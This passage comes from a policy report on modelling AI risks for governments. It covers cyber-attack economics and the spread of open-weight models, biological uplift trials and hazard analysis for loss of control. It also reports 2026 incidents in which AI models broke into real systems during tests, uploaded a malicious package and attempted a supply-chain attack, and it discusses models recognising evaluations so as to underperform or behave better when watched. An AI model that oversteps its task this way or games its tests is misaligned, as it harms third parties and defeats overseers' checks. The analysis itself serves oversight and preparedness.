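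Two theoretical papers do include both sides' reactions. In *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026), a defender moves first and divides its spending between preventing break-ins and repairing the damage quickly, knowing that the attacker will respond. One option is to spend just enough to make attacking unprofitable. The paper uses illustrative numbers rather than data on attacks. In *The Adversarial Discount* (2026), more spending on AI defences also increases the attacker's return on AI. For example, an AI that can fool automated monitoring is of little use to a criminal while few companies have such monitoring, but becomes valuable once most of them do. If this happened in the invented example, the £25 million saving would shrink as the gangs adapted.

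### What governments have said

British intelligence analysts usually express likelihood in words, and the UK Government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) gives the probability range for each term. The table sets those ranges beside judgements from the NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* (May 2025).

| Term | Approximate probability | NCSC judgement for the period to 2027 |
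|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | Up to 5% | Everyone has access to AI for cyber defence |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% | None |
| Unlikely | 25–35% | Someone develops fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks |
| Realistic possibility | 40% to under 50% | Critical systems become more vulnerable to advanced attackers, if defences lag or don't change |
| Likely or probable | 55–75% | The release of capable open models makes it easier to build similar tools |
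| Highly likely | 80–90% | More states and other groups gain AI-enabled tools for break-ins |
| Almost certain | 95% to under 100% | AI makes parts of a break-in more effective and efficient |

By "unlikely", the NCSC meant that fully automated advanced attacks had a roughly one in three chance, which is too high to ignore. Under the official guidance, analysts also rate their confidence as high, moderate or low, based on the quality of the evidence and how quickly the subject is changing. The NCSC included no such ratings in the public version of its assessment, though it warned that technical surprise is likely.

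In 2025 AISI tested the first model that could complete cyber tasks normally requiring more than ten years of experience. In April 2026 it tested a preview of Anthropic's Claude Mythos and found the model, as quoted by POST, "capable of autonomously attacking small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems". This finding prompted the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and the Cabinet Office to warn business leaders about AI cyber threats in an open letter.

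AISI tests this ability on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with weaknesses for the model to find. One range represents a company with about 20 computers. Attacking it takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. At the time of that warning, the ranges had no human defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm, so AISI limited its conclusion to weakly defended systems. Anthropic has since disclosed that its models also broke into real systems during badly configured tests.

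It's hard to say whether the NCSC was wrong, because an event with a one-in-three chance happens fairly often and the NCSC didn't define "advanced". One analyst could cite the April result as a fully automated attack, and another could reply that breaching a small, badly defended network doesn't require an advanced one. The NCSC could make its next assessment easier to score by specifying the kind of network and defences it has in mind.

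In June 2026 the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, jointly warned that "the timeline is not years, it is months", as quoted in Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes*. They advised organisations to cut unnecessary connections to their systems, install security fixes faster, deal with unsupported software, restrict who can log in to critical systems, and rehearse for a breach. The warning is more urgent than the NCSC's assessment but less precise, and the passages that Computer Weekly quotes contain no probabilities. Companies can follow the advice without knowing how fast AI will improve, because it would make sense even if progress stopped.

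### How long before anyone can do it

A threat model also needs to estimate when each type of attacker will have the capability. The most capable models usually appear first as closed models, which people can use only through the developer's service, so the developer can watch for misuse and ban customers. Some months later, an open-weight model catches up, and anyone can run it privately and remove its safeguards. The speed of this spread, called diffusion, determines how long defenders have to prepare.

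Barry estimated in October 2026 that open-weight models were six to seven months behind closed models in cybersecurity (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Epoch AI). Barry compared the scores of GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model from Z.ai, with those of earlier closed models. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* had put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The four-month figure came from short tasks that each test one skill, and the seven-month figure came from long attacks on AISI's cyber ranges.

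AISI's most recent result implies a gap of about five months, which is within the range it gave in July but slightly below Barry's estimate. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares the two models on three new cyber ranges with stronger security. Mythos 5 came out in June, and the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, another Chinese model, followed in November. Neither model completed AISI's hardest range. The gap has stayed broadly the same since July, but the models anyone can download have become much more dangerous.

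The safeguards on open models do little to extend the gap. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated tests. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM's developer, Z.ai, but SaferAI found something similar for the previous version, GLM-5.2, which refused none of its offensive cyber tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Cost is not much of an obstacle either. A long run on AISI's range cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although the DeepSeek model was less capable.

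A developer can still give defenders more time. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai postponed the release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks to test and strengthen its security, and gave selected security companies access first. Two weeks is short compared with a gap of six months, but long enough for at least one round of urgent fixes.

### What six months leaves for patching

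A head start of six to seven months gives defenders 26 to 30 weeks. Anthropic used the head start from Mythos Preview to let trusted defenders search important software for flaws, and they found more than 10,000. Fixing that many in 26 weeks means fixing almost 400 a week, and every organisation that uses the software then has to install the fixes. A browser maker that updates weekly can release 26 rounds of fixes in that time, but a hospital that updates its equipment twice a year would install fixes only once.

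The six months apply only to flaws that attackers have yet to find. A published fix shows them where to look, and the NCSC wrote in 2025 that the time between the disclosure of a flaw and its exploitation had already shrunk to days. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested whether AI could turn fixes into attacks on Firefox, whose developers publish the code of a fix before users receive it. GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Each attack took less than two days and cost about $1,000 in computing.

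Those figures somewhat understate an attacker's costs, because the researchers spent more than $100,000 in total, including the cost of building a realistic test environment. They also spent about $100,000 on attacks against Google's Chrome browser, all of which failed. Still, a criminal group would have to pay for the preparation only once. Ament and colleagues conclude that even weekly updates may be too slow, and recommend that developers keep fixes private until they are ready to send them out.

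A government that wants to use the gap well would therefore set targets for software makers to find and fix old flaws within about six months of a jump in closed models' abilities, and for users to install each published fix within days. The second target is harder for the British state. In 2024 officials classed 28 per cent of the public sector's computer systems as "risky legacy", meaning old, difficult to update and at high risk of attack.

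### Weaknesses in encryption

Late in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic told the US government that their AI research had exposed weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages, payments and passwords secret. In early December, according to Digg's summary of a New York Times report, the US National Security Agency asked both companies to pause this research and limit further work to a small team in contact with the agency. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December, the companies did not announce a pause. They said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, that they had restricted access to the findings, and that they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks.

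A risk register can easily miss a danger like this. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* describes how the British government scores malicious risks by weighing attackers' intent against their capability. That works for a known gang with known tools, but officials can't list a specific mathematical flaw before somebody finds it. They could instead list the consequence, such as "a widely used form of encryption stops working", and departments could plan how to replace the encryption without knowing why it had failed.

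The expected-loss formula would also understate the problem. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance each year that a flaw in a shared encryption method costs 10,000 companies £0.5 million each. The expected loss is £50 million a year, the same as for the extortion gangs with AI. But the gangs cause roughly that loss every year, while the flaw causes no loss in most years and £5 billion in a year when it is exploited. Murray and colleagues suggest that decision-makers may prefer to know the probability that losses exceed a given amount, and that figure is more useful for flaws of this kind.

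The case for a pause is that each new finding could leak or be stolen, and that replacing encryption in banks, phones and government systems usually takes years. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued against slowing down in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (December 2026). She favours careful disclosure, but says nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies. The record of open-weight models supports her. If other developers reach the same ability within about six months, a pause delays the discovery by months at most, and leaves defenders knowing less about what they need to replace. Restricting who sees the findings seems better, provided that the government uses the time to work on replacements.

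### Whether AI favours attackers or defenders

The argument that AI favours attackers rests partly on cost. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) points out that attackers can afford to fail repeatedly, and that AI agents can probe thousands of targets at almost no extra cost. If an attempt costs £2 and a success earns £10,000, an attacker breaks even with one success in 5,000 attempts. Defenders, however, have to stop nearly every attempt. They also tend to adopt new tools more slowly than attackers, which is one reason Murray and colleagues left AI-assisted defences out of their models.

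Defenders also have advantages. They can examine their own source code, they sometimes get the best models first, and one fix can protect every user of a program. Researchers quoted in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) propose having AI rewrite large programs to make them more secure. The researchers who made the argument about cheap attempts conclude from it that defenders should build hacking agents and find their own weaknesses before criminals do.

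Evidence from real attacks has not settled the matter. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that AI has made attacks faster and larger in scale, but that its effect on their frequency is unknown, because a recorded increase could come from better detection. In October 2026 so many serious flaws came to light at once that people called it "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, took it as the moment when the risks began to materialise. He also thought the strain on emergency responders looked like "the system working", as more people and money went into repairing the internet. A surge in disclosed flaws is ambiguous evidence of risk, because defenders can fix the flaws they disclose. A count of successful break-ins and their costs would be better evidence, but victims often don't report them.

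AI's effect on security probably differs between organisations. The NCSC judged it almost certain that a divide would open between systems that keep pace with AI-enabled threats and a large number that don't. Software companies with early access to the best models may well end up safer. Hospitals, councils and small firms with old equipment will probably be worse off for at least the next few years, because attackers gain new tools within months, while these organisations take many years to replace their systems.

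An average success rate hides this difference. In the invented example, AI gives the gangs 2,000 attempts with a 5 per cent chance of success. Suppose half the attempts target companies that install fixes within days, where 1 per cent succeed, and half target companies that take months, where 9 per cent succeed. The total loss is still £50 million, but the slow companies bear £45 million of it. Halving the success rate against them would save £22.5 million a year, compared with £2.5 million for the fast ones. A government with a limited budget should spend most of it on the slow companies, even though the fast ones are easier to work with and more likely to ask for help.

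## Modelling biological misuse and loss of control

Cyber analysts can work from past attacks, but there are almost no past cases of a small group carrying out a biological attack with AI help, or of an AI system that its operators could not stop. Estimates of attempts per year, the first term of the expected-loss formula, are therefore little more than guesses for these threats.

For biological weapons, analysts avoid this problem by assuming that a group has already decided to try. They estimate its chance of success and run experiments to find out which parts of the work AI makes easier. Loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside anyone's authority in ways that are hard to stop, may involve no attacker. Analysts can study the organisation that runs the system and look for ways its controls could fail, without estimating how likely those failures are.

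### Finding the bottleneck in a biological attack

A biological attack has five broad stages. A group has to want mass harm (intent), understand how to cause it (knowledge), obtain what it needs (materials), make something that works (production) and spread it (release). The bottleneck is the stage at which most groups would fail. The numbers below are invented and apply to a group that already has the intent.

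| | Without AI | AI helps on paper only | AI also helps in the laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 20% | 80% | 80% |
| Materials | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Production | 5% | 5% | 15% |
| Release | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Chance that the whole attack succeeds | 0.12% | 0.48% | 1.44% |

Written help from AI makes the attack four times as likely to succeed, and even perfect knowledge would then raise that chance by only another quarter. The chance of succeeding at production, the bottleneck, could still rise from 5 per cent to 100, which would make the attack 20 times as likely to succeed. Further AI progress could therefore raise the risk most at the production stage, and a government that can fund only one experiment should test whether AI makes production easier.

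Governments can also act on stages that AI doesn't affect, for example by requiring checks on people who buy materials. Officials can introduce such checks without knowing how good AI is at biology.

Intent is the hardest stage to estimate. AI could affect it too, because more groups may try if success looks more likely. About 80 officials, researchers and industry figures discussed such risks at the US Capitol in September 2025. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026), participants suggested watching for increased bioweapons activity as an early warning.

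### What tests and trials can show

Question tests are the easiest way to gather evidence. The UK AI Security Institute wrote more than 280 open-ended biology questions, on which people with doctorates or similar experience scored 38 per cent. The best models scored up to 60 per cent higher in relative terms, which implies a score of about 61 per cent. This is good evidence about the knowledge stage, but the testers knew what to ask and could recognise a good answer, and a novice may not be able to do either.

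Comparisons with experts on longer tasks come closer to real work. AISI also had models write laboratory instructions, scored the instructions out of ten, and had some tested in a laboratory to check the scores. Models first produced workable instructions in late 2024. They were up to 90 per cent better than experts at advising people whose experiments had gone wrong, though they still struggled to complete a genetic design from start to finish.

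Neither kind of test measures uplift, which is how much better a person does with an AI system than without it. To measure it, researchers need two groups of similar people, one with AI and one with only the internet. When AISI compared non-experts in this way, the odds of writing workable instructions were 4.7 times as high in the AI group, with a confidence interval of 2.8 to 7.9. If 20 per cent of the internet group had succeeded, odds 4.7 times as high would mean a success rate of about 54 per cent with AI, which is 2.7 times as high, not 4.7 times as people often assume.

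*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports a broader comparison, in which novices worked on eight sets of computer-based problems relevant to biosecurity, for up to 13 hours on the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts with only the internet attempted four of the sets, and novices with AI beat them on three. The models often did better alone than when novices used them, so the novices could have got more help from the models than they did.

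The best evidence on production comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). Researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a laboratory with either AI or only the internet. In 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, the novices attempted five tasks that together modelled the workflow for making a virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) completed the workflow, compared with five in the internet group (6.6 per cent).

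The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. The researchers pooled the results and estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The true effect could therefore be anything from a drop of about a quarter to more than a doubling.

### Whether help on paper carries over to the laboratory

Anyone who doubts that AI adds much to biological risk can cite this trial. The novices who could consult AI for two months still mostly failed, as one would expect if laboratory work depends on manual skill and on noticing when something looks wrong. The researchers registered the trial before it began, which left them little room to pick a convenient result afterwards. The Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry body, helped fund the trial and had a seat on the board that authorised publication, but it had no authority over the design.

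However, the trial was too small to rule out a large effect on completing the whole workflow. Even if ten people in the AI group and five in the other had finished, the difference would not have been statistically significant on a standard test. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the completion rate from 6.6 per cent, researchers would need about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many as they had.

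The models have also changed. By February 2026, when the results came out, METR's time horizon was already about five times as long as in August 2025. The trial covered only novices, and a group with one trained technician starts much closer to success. The troubleshooting advice that AISI tested may matter more for such a group than it did for beginners.

An official filling in the table today could reasonably assume a large uplift in knowledge. For production, the trial supports a small uplift for complete beginners using mid-2025 models and a wide range for everyone else. The main result was not statistically significant, but entering zero for that reason would be a mistake. A government should fund a larger trial that includes people with some training, and repeat it when models improve sharply.

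### Hazard analysis for loss of control

*Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) divides loss of control into three grades, based on how severe the harm is and how long it persists. The lowest is deviation, in which a system does something unwanted but causes limited harm. The next is bounded loss of control, in which the harm is grave but people can still contain it. The highest is strict loss of control, in which they cannot.

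Analysts can look for routes to any of these with System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which engineers use for aircraft, railways and defence systems. Accidents often happen when every part works as designed but the parts interact badly, so an STPA analyst studies who controls what as well as which part might break. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applies the method to AI and describes four stages. An invented example shows how they work.

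Suppose a benefits office lets an AI agent install security fixes on its servers overnight. The analyst first lists the losses the office cannot accept: claimants go unpaid, personal data leaks, or the agent keeps acting where nobody can stop it. The last of these could happen if, for example, the agent has a login the office can't cancel. The analyst therefore sets a rule that the office must be able to cancel every login the agent has.

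The second stage is a diagram of who controls what. A manager decides which servers the agent may change, and the agent sends commands to those servers. A monitoring program reads the commands and alerts a duty engineer, who can cancel the agent's logins. The diagram has one set of arrows for commands and another for the information that comes back.

In the third stage, the analyst takes each command in turn and asks how it could be unsafe. For the engineer's command to cancel the agent's logins, the answers might be:

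| Way of going wrong | In the benefits office |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives the command | The agent creates a second login and the engineer does nothing |
| The command itself causes harm | The engineer cuts the agent off halfway through an update and payments stop |
| The command comes at the wrong time | The engineer acts an hour late, after the agent has used the second login to reach other servers |
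| The command lasts for the wrong time | The engineer restores access before anyone has removed the second login |

Finally, the analyst writes loss scenarios, which are short accounts of why each of these might happen. The engineer could be an hour late because the monitoring program accepted the agent's explanation that the second login was part of the update. The office would then need a separate record of new logins that doesn't rely on what the agent reports. Or the engineer could have seen the alert at once but needed approval from a manager who was asleep, in which case the remedy is to give the engineer that authority in advance.

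None of these accounts requires hostile aims or a probability, so the method suits a threat with no track record. It also finds failures by people and organisations, which a test of the model alone would miss. Mylius reports that AI companies' safety frameworks mention workshops and expert discussions but no systematic method of finding hazards. In a pilot at Google, two engineers working part-time for five months found defects in one of the company's services. According to Google, finding them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

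STPA produces long lists and doesn't rank the items on them. Mylius's diagram for one AI agent at one company has at least 24 commands, so the analyst has nearly a hundred combinations to consider. The method also depends on the diagram being complete, and an analyst who draws it from the system's documentation will leave out any connection that nobody knows about.

### The break-ins of 2026

Testers of Anthropic's models missed such a connection. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the test environment connected. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.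 Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests, as CNN reported in August and The Indian Express in September.

In a separate case in July, AISI deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, because a real attacker would have it, and asked the model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the task and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). It also attempted a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people will install.

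These cases confirm several steps in the threat models, including that AI agents sometimes take unauthorised, harmful actions to finish a task. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic attributed the incidents to a failure of its operational security and to two faults in the AI models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

A model's own judgement of what is off limits is also a poor safeguard. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, re-created the test in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly.

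Detection was slow as well. Anthropic did not find one of its four cases, which dates from January, until August. Its first search covered about 141,000 test records and missed the set that contained this case. A second search, of about 481 million records, found no further cases as serious. Detection worked better in another of UK AISI's tests, which a configuration error had made impossible to solve. UK AISI reported that the model set off a security alert when it ran code on an outside service to try to get into the test's own infrastructure. No damage followed.

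The incidents don't confirm the later steps, in which a system tries to escape and people cannot stop it. The models were pursuing tasks that testers had given them, and Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its four cases. These incidents count as deviations on Stix and colleagues' scale. The testers had also switched off the safeguards against cyber misuse that Anthropic puts on its released models, so the cases are weak evidence of how often customers' agents would do the same.

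They also do not provide the missing rate of attempts. Nine runs in 43 is 21 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of about 11 to 35 per cent. Anthropic's first search found three cases in 141,000 records, or 1 in 47,000, but the model may never have reached the internet in many of those records. An analyst could defend either figure as the frequency of unauthorised attacks, but neither measures how often such attacks occur in ordinary use.

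AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after its incident. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that by 1 October the institute had tightened internet access, begun monitoring tests as they ran, and reassessed their design. It could then resume most of the paused tests. The pause was sensible, but for about two months the government had less new evidence about the most dangerous cyber capabilities.

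### Planning a response

RAND had published an outline for responding to loss of control a year before these disclosures. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) divides the response into detection, escalation and containment.

On detection, they found that governments and companies had no shared definition of loss of control or agreed warning signs, and that outsiders did little to check developers' tests. They recommend agreeing on a definition and criteria, improving the tests, and sharing more information, including about who holds large amounts of computing power. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* has since proposed seven indicators, including scheming, manipulation and deception. Those three would probably have missed Anthropic's four cases, in which the models were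 reckless rather than secretive. A government's list should therefore also include overreach, such as an agent using a login or network that its task didn't require.

Somani and colleagues found no clear threshold at which an incident should trigger an emergency response. They want developers to write escalation procedures and practise them, and governments to consider compulsory reporting and to protect whistleblowers. The 2026 cases suggest that one useful test for a threshold is whether the developer can show that the model no longer has access to the outside system. If the developer can't, the incident is still going on, however small the damage so far.

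Containment is the least developed part. Firewalls and malware detection may not be enough, and any measure may fail if a system has gained control of substantial resources before anyone notices. Somani and colleagues ask developers to prepare fast, flexible measures and governments to help secure model weights. Ministers will also hesitate to shut down a data centre that hospitals or food suppliers depend on, so backup systems for those services make a shutdown order more believable. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) report in *Infinite Potential* that participants in a RAND crisis exercise on rogue AI agents wanted a detailed response plan before any such crisis.

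Chinese officials work with similar threat models. A national standards committee, TC260, recognises both weapons misuse and loss of control in its AI safety framework, and in 2025 it made preventing loss of control a governing principle, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025).

### How seriously to take these threats

The International AI Safety Report 2026, published in February before the disclosures, took a middle position. It assessed that current systems lacked the abilities needed for a lasting loss of control but were improving in relevant areas, and that experts disagreed widely about how likely such a loss was. It also noted that several companies had added safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that their new models would help novices make biological weapons. According to the report, it was hard to tell how much practical obstacles,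 such as obtaining materials, still held people back.

Among the sceptical views that the Federation of American Scientists recorded, some put human-level AI ten to twenty years away, and others held that the idea was too incoherent or too distant to deserve policymakers' sustained attention. A background paper for the meeting described the view that AI is a "normal technology" like electricity, which society will absorb slowly, and that making models larger will bring diminishing returns. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, helped organise and pay for the meeting.

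The prediction of diminishing returns looks weak after the progress of 2026. The prediction of slow adoption has held up better, and it fits the gap between agents' test scores and their performance at work. But slow adoption does little to prevent accidents during development. The break-ins happened in tests, before any hospital or bank had to decide whether to use the models. The sceptics' best remaining argument is that there is still no real case of the threat model's later steps. That is a reason to spend modestly on those steps and put more effort into the early ones, where failures are already happening.

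### When models recognise tests

Everyone in this dispute relies on test results, which are becoming harder to interpret. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported in December that models increasingly suspect when someone is testing them. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* describes two ways a model might exploit this. It could underperform on a test of dangerous abilities, or behave better during a test than it would in real use. Apollo Research (2026) adds that more capable models will probably be better at hiding that they have recognised a test.

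Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse. In the AISI incident, Mythos 5 treated attacking its targets as permissible because they were supposedly not real. A government therefore cannot correct for test awareness by assuming that every result is too favourable. Developers do not supply the correction either. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, notes that Anthropic found signs of this awareness shaping a choice in 43 per cent of its audit records for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. The company gave little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour.

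Passing a safety test is much less reassuring if unsafe models can detect the test and hide their faults, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose officials think a new model has a 10 per cent chance of being unsafe. Safe models pass the test 95 per cent of the time and unsafe ones 20 per cent. A pass then lowers the chance that the model is unsafe to about 2 per cent, and a failure raises it to 64 per cent. If unsafe models often detect the test and so pass it 60 per cent of the time, a pass lowers the chance only to about 7 per cent, while a failure still raises it to 47 per cent.

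Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. A pass deserves less trust, and a government should not give a model access to sensitive systems on that basis alone. Officials can rely more on limits that hold whether or not the model treats its situation as real, such as a network with no route to the internet and logins that expire after each task, provided someone has checked that these limits are in place.

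## Modelling disruption to jobs, growth and financial markets

AI could also do serious harm while working exactly as its developers intend, if it takes over people's work faster than they can find other jobs. It could do harm by disappointing people too, because investors have lent huge sums on the assumption that it will be profitable. A finance ministry therefore has at least four shocks to model:

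- People lose their jobs, or never get one, because AI does the work. Economists call this displacement.
- A few companies or countries take most of the gains.
- Tax revenue falls, because governments raise much of it from wages.
- Investment in AI drops sharply, and lenders and shareholders lose money.

If AI succeeds, it displaces workers, concentrates gains and reduces tax revenue, while investment can fall if AI disappoints. These shocks could also happen together, because AI might do people's work very well but still be a poor investment, for example if open-weight models forced prices down.

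### From exposed jobs to unemployment

A displacement model starts with exposed occupations, which have many tasks that AI could do or speed up. In a country with 30 million workers, for example, 12 million might be in exposed occupations.

The analyst then estimates how much of the work AI will take over and how many jobs that removes. If AI does 30 per cent of the work in exposed occupations and sales stay the same, employers need 30 per cent fewer workers, a loss of 3.6 million jobs. But AI also makes services cheaper, so customers may buy more of them. If sales rise by about 14 per cent, employers need 80 per cent of their current staff (0.7 × 1.14), and the other 20 per cent, or 2.4 million workers, are displaced. Sales would have to rise by about 43 per cent for no workers to be displaced.

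However, companies may not pass the savings on. Genre and Parpais (2026), of the Banque de France, the French central bank, reported on a survey of some 7,000 French firms conducted between February and April 2026. Over the next three years, the firms expected no significant fall in their selling prices and a moderately negative effect on employment. Analysts who assume that cheaper services will preserve most jobs should explain why these firms are wrong.

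The next input is the speed of adoption. Two-thirds of the French firms with 20 or more employees already used generative AI, but only 31 per cent of those users, or about a fifth of the whole group, had seen productivity gains. Counting the firms that use AI therefore overstates how much work it has taken over. In the example, employers shed the 2.4 million jobs evenly over three years, or 0.8 million a year.

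The last input is the time people take to find new work. The number out of work at any moment is the number displaced each year multiplied by the years each person spends looking. If finding work takes nine months, that is 0.8 million × 0.75 = 0.6 million people, or 2 per cent of the workforce. If it takes two years, it is 1.6 million, or 5.3 per cent. The table gives the peak addition to existing unemployment for other speeds.

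| Time over which 2.4 million people are displaced | Nine months to find work | Two years to find work |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 1.8 million (6%) | 2.4 million (8%) |
| Three years | 0.6 million (2%) | 1.6 million (5.3%) |
| Ten years | 0.18 million (0.6%) | 0.48 million (1.6%) |

The same number of people lose their jobs in every case, but the number out of work at the peak varies more than tenfold. How quickly people lose jobs and find new ones matters as much as the total, although public debate is mostly about the total. A government can probably do more to shorten job searches, through retraining and help with moving, than to change how quickly companies adopt AI.

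The table treats speed and search time as independent, which is too optimistic. If 2.4 million people with similar skills all start looking for work in the same year, each of them will take longer to find it. Some groups will also have a harder time than others, so a good model would use a separate search time for each group. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* describes work by Manning and Aguirre on which people and places would adapt more easily to losing jobs to AI.

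Employers can also cut jobs without dismissing anyone. If 10 per cent of the exposed workers retire or resign each year, they leave 1.2 million vacancies. Employers who fill only a third of those vacancies cut 0.8 million jobs a year. School-leavers, graduates and people trying to change jobs then struggle to find work, and a government that measures job losses by counting redundancies would miss these cuts.

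### Lost tax and concentrated gains

If each person out of work costs the state £20,000 a year in lost tax and extra benefits, 0.6 million people out of work would cost it £12 billion a year, and 1.6 million would cost it £32 billion.

The tax a state loses when AI replaces a worker depends partly on who supplies the AI. Suppose an employee costs her company £40,000 a year, of which £12,000 goes to the state in income tax and social contributions. The company replaces her with an AI service from a foreign supplier. If the service costs £5,000 a year, the company's profit rises by £35,000, and a 25 per cent tax on profits brings in £8,750. The state then loses £3,250 a year in tax while the employee is out of work. If the supplier has few competitors and charges £30,000, profit rises by only £10,000, the tax on the increase is £2,500, and the state loses £9,500.

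If a displaced worker finds an equally well-paid job, the state gains overall in both cases. A country that buys its AI from a few foreign companies is most at risk if its displaced workers also take a long time to find work. The Government Office for Science includes this combination in its 2026 scenarios.

### What the 2026 studies found

The most detailed American evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which used payroll records to follow between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month at companies that use the payroll provider ADP. The study sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI and compared employment in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, with employment in June 2026.

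Total employment in the sample rose by about 6 per cent, and by about 4 per cent even in the most exposed group. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10 per cent in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the other three groups (1 − 0.89/1.10). A year earlier, the gap was 15 per cent. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

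Employers had hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. The declines were concentrated in occupations where, according to records of how people use Anthropic's Claude, AI mainly did tasks in place of workers. Employment was flat or rising in occupations where people mainly used AI to help with their own work.

Even if AI caused the whole gap, it would account for fairly few jobs. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10 per cent of the sample, and about 57 per cent of their jobs were in the two most exposed groups. A gap of 21 percentage points among these exposed young workers comes to at most 1.2 per cent of all jobs in the sample over three and a half years, compared with 8 per cent over three years in the invented example.

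AI may not have caused all of the fall in young people's employment in the jobs most exposed to it. Iscenko and Millet (2026) argue that the decline began too early for ChatGPT to have started it, because vacancies in these jobs peaked in March and April 2022, more than six months before ChatGPT was released. Interest rates are another possible explanation, since many technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and stopped when rates rose. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this by adjusting for how sensitive each occupation is to rates. With or without the adjustment, young people's employment in the most exposed group fell by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed. They also point out that the gap kept widening long after rates peaked.

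Education is a more serious problem for Brynjolfsson and colleagues. When they compared occupations with similar shares of graduates, the fall halved to about 9 points. Adjusting for interest rates and working from home as well reduced it to 8 points, with a 95 per cent interval from a fall of 19 to a rise of 3. Young graduates may be struggling for reasons unrelated to AI. Or AI may be best at the textbook knowledge that graduates bring to a first job, in which case the adjustment removes part of the real effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused the fall. AI probably explains part of the gap, since interest rates do not easily explain the difference between jobs where AI replaces workers and jobs where it helps them, but 19 per cent is too high as a central estimate of AI's effect.

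In *Generative AI*, published by the Banque de France in October 2026, French researchers Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues counted new permanent contracts and found that hiring of young people had fallen further in occupations where AI can most easily do or assist the work. The study covered more than 1,500 occupations, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026). Since November 2022, permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 had fallen by 28.3 per cent in the most exposed occupations and 7.5 per cent in the least exposed. The headline of Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* put the loss at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for young people. However, fewer contracts were also ending, and total employment did not differ significantly between companies that used AI intensively and other companies.

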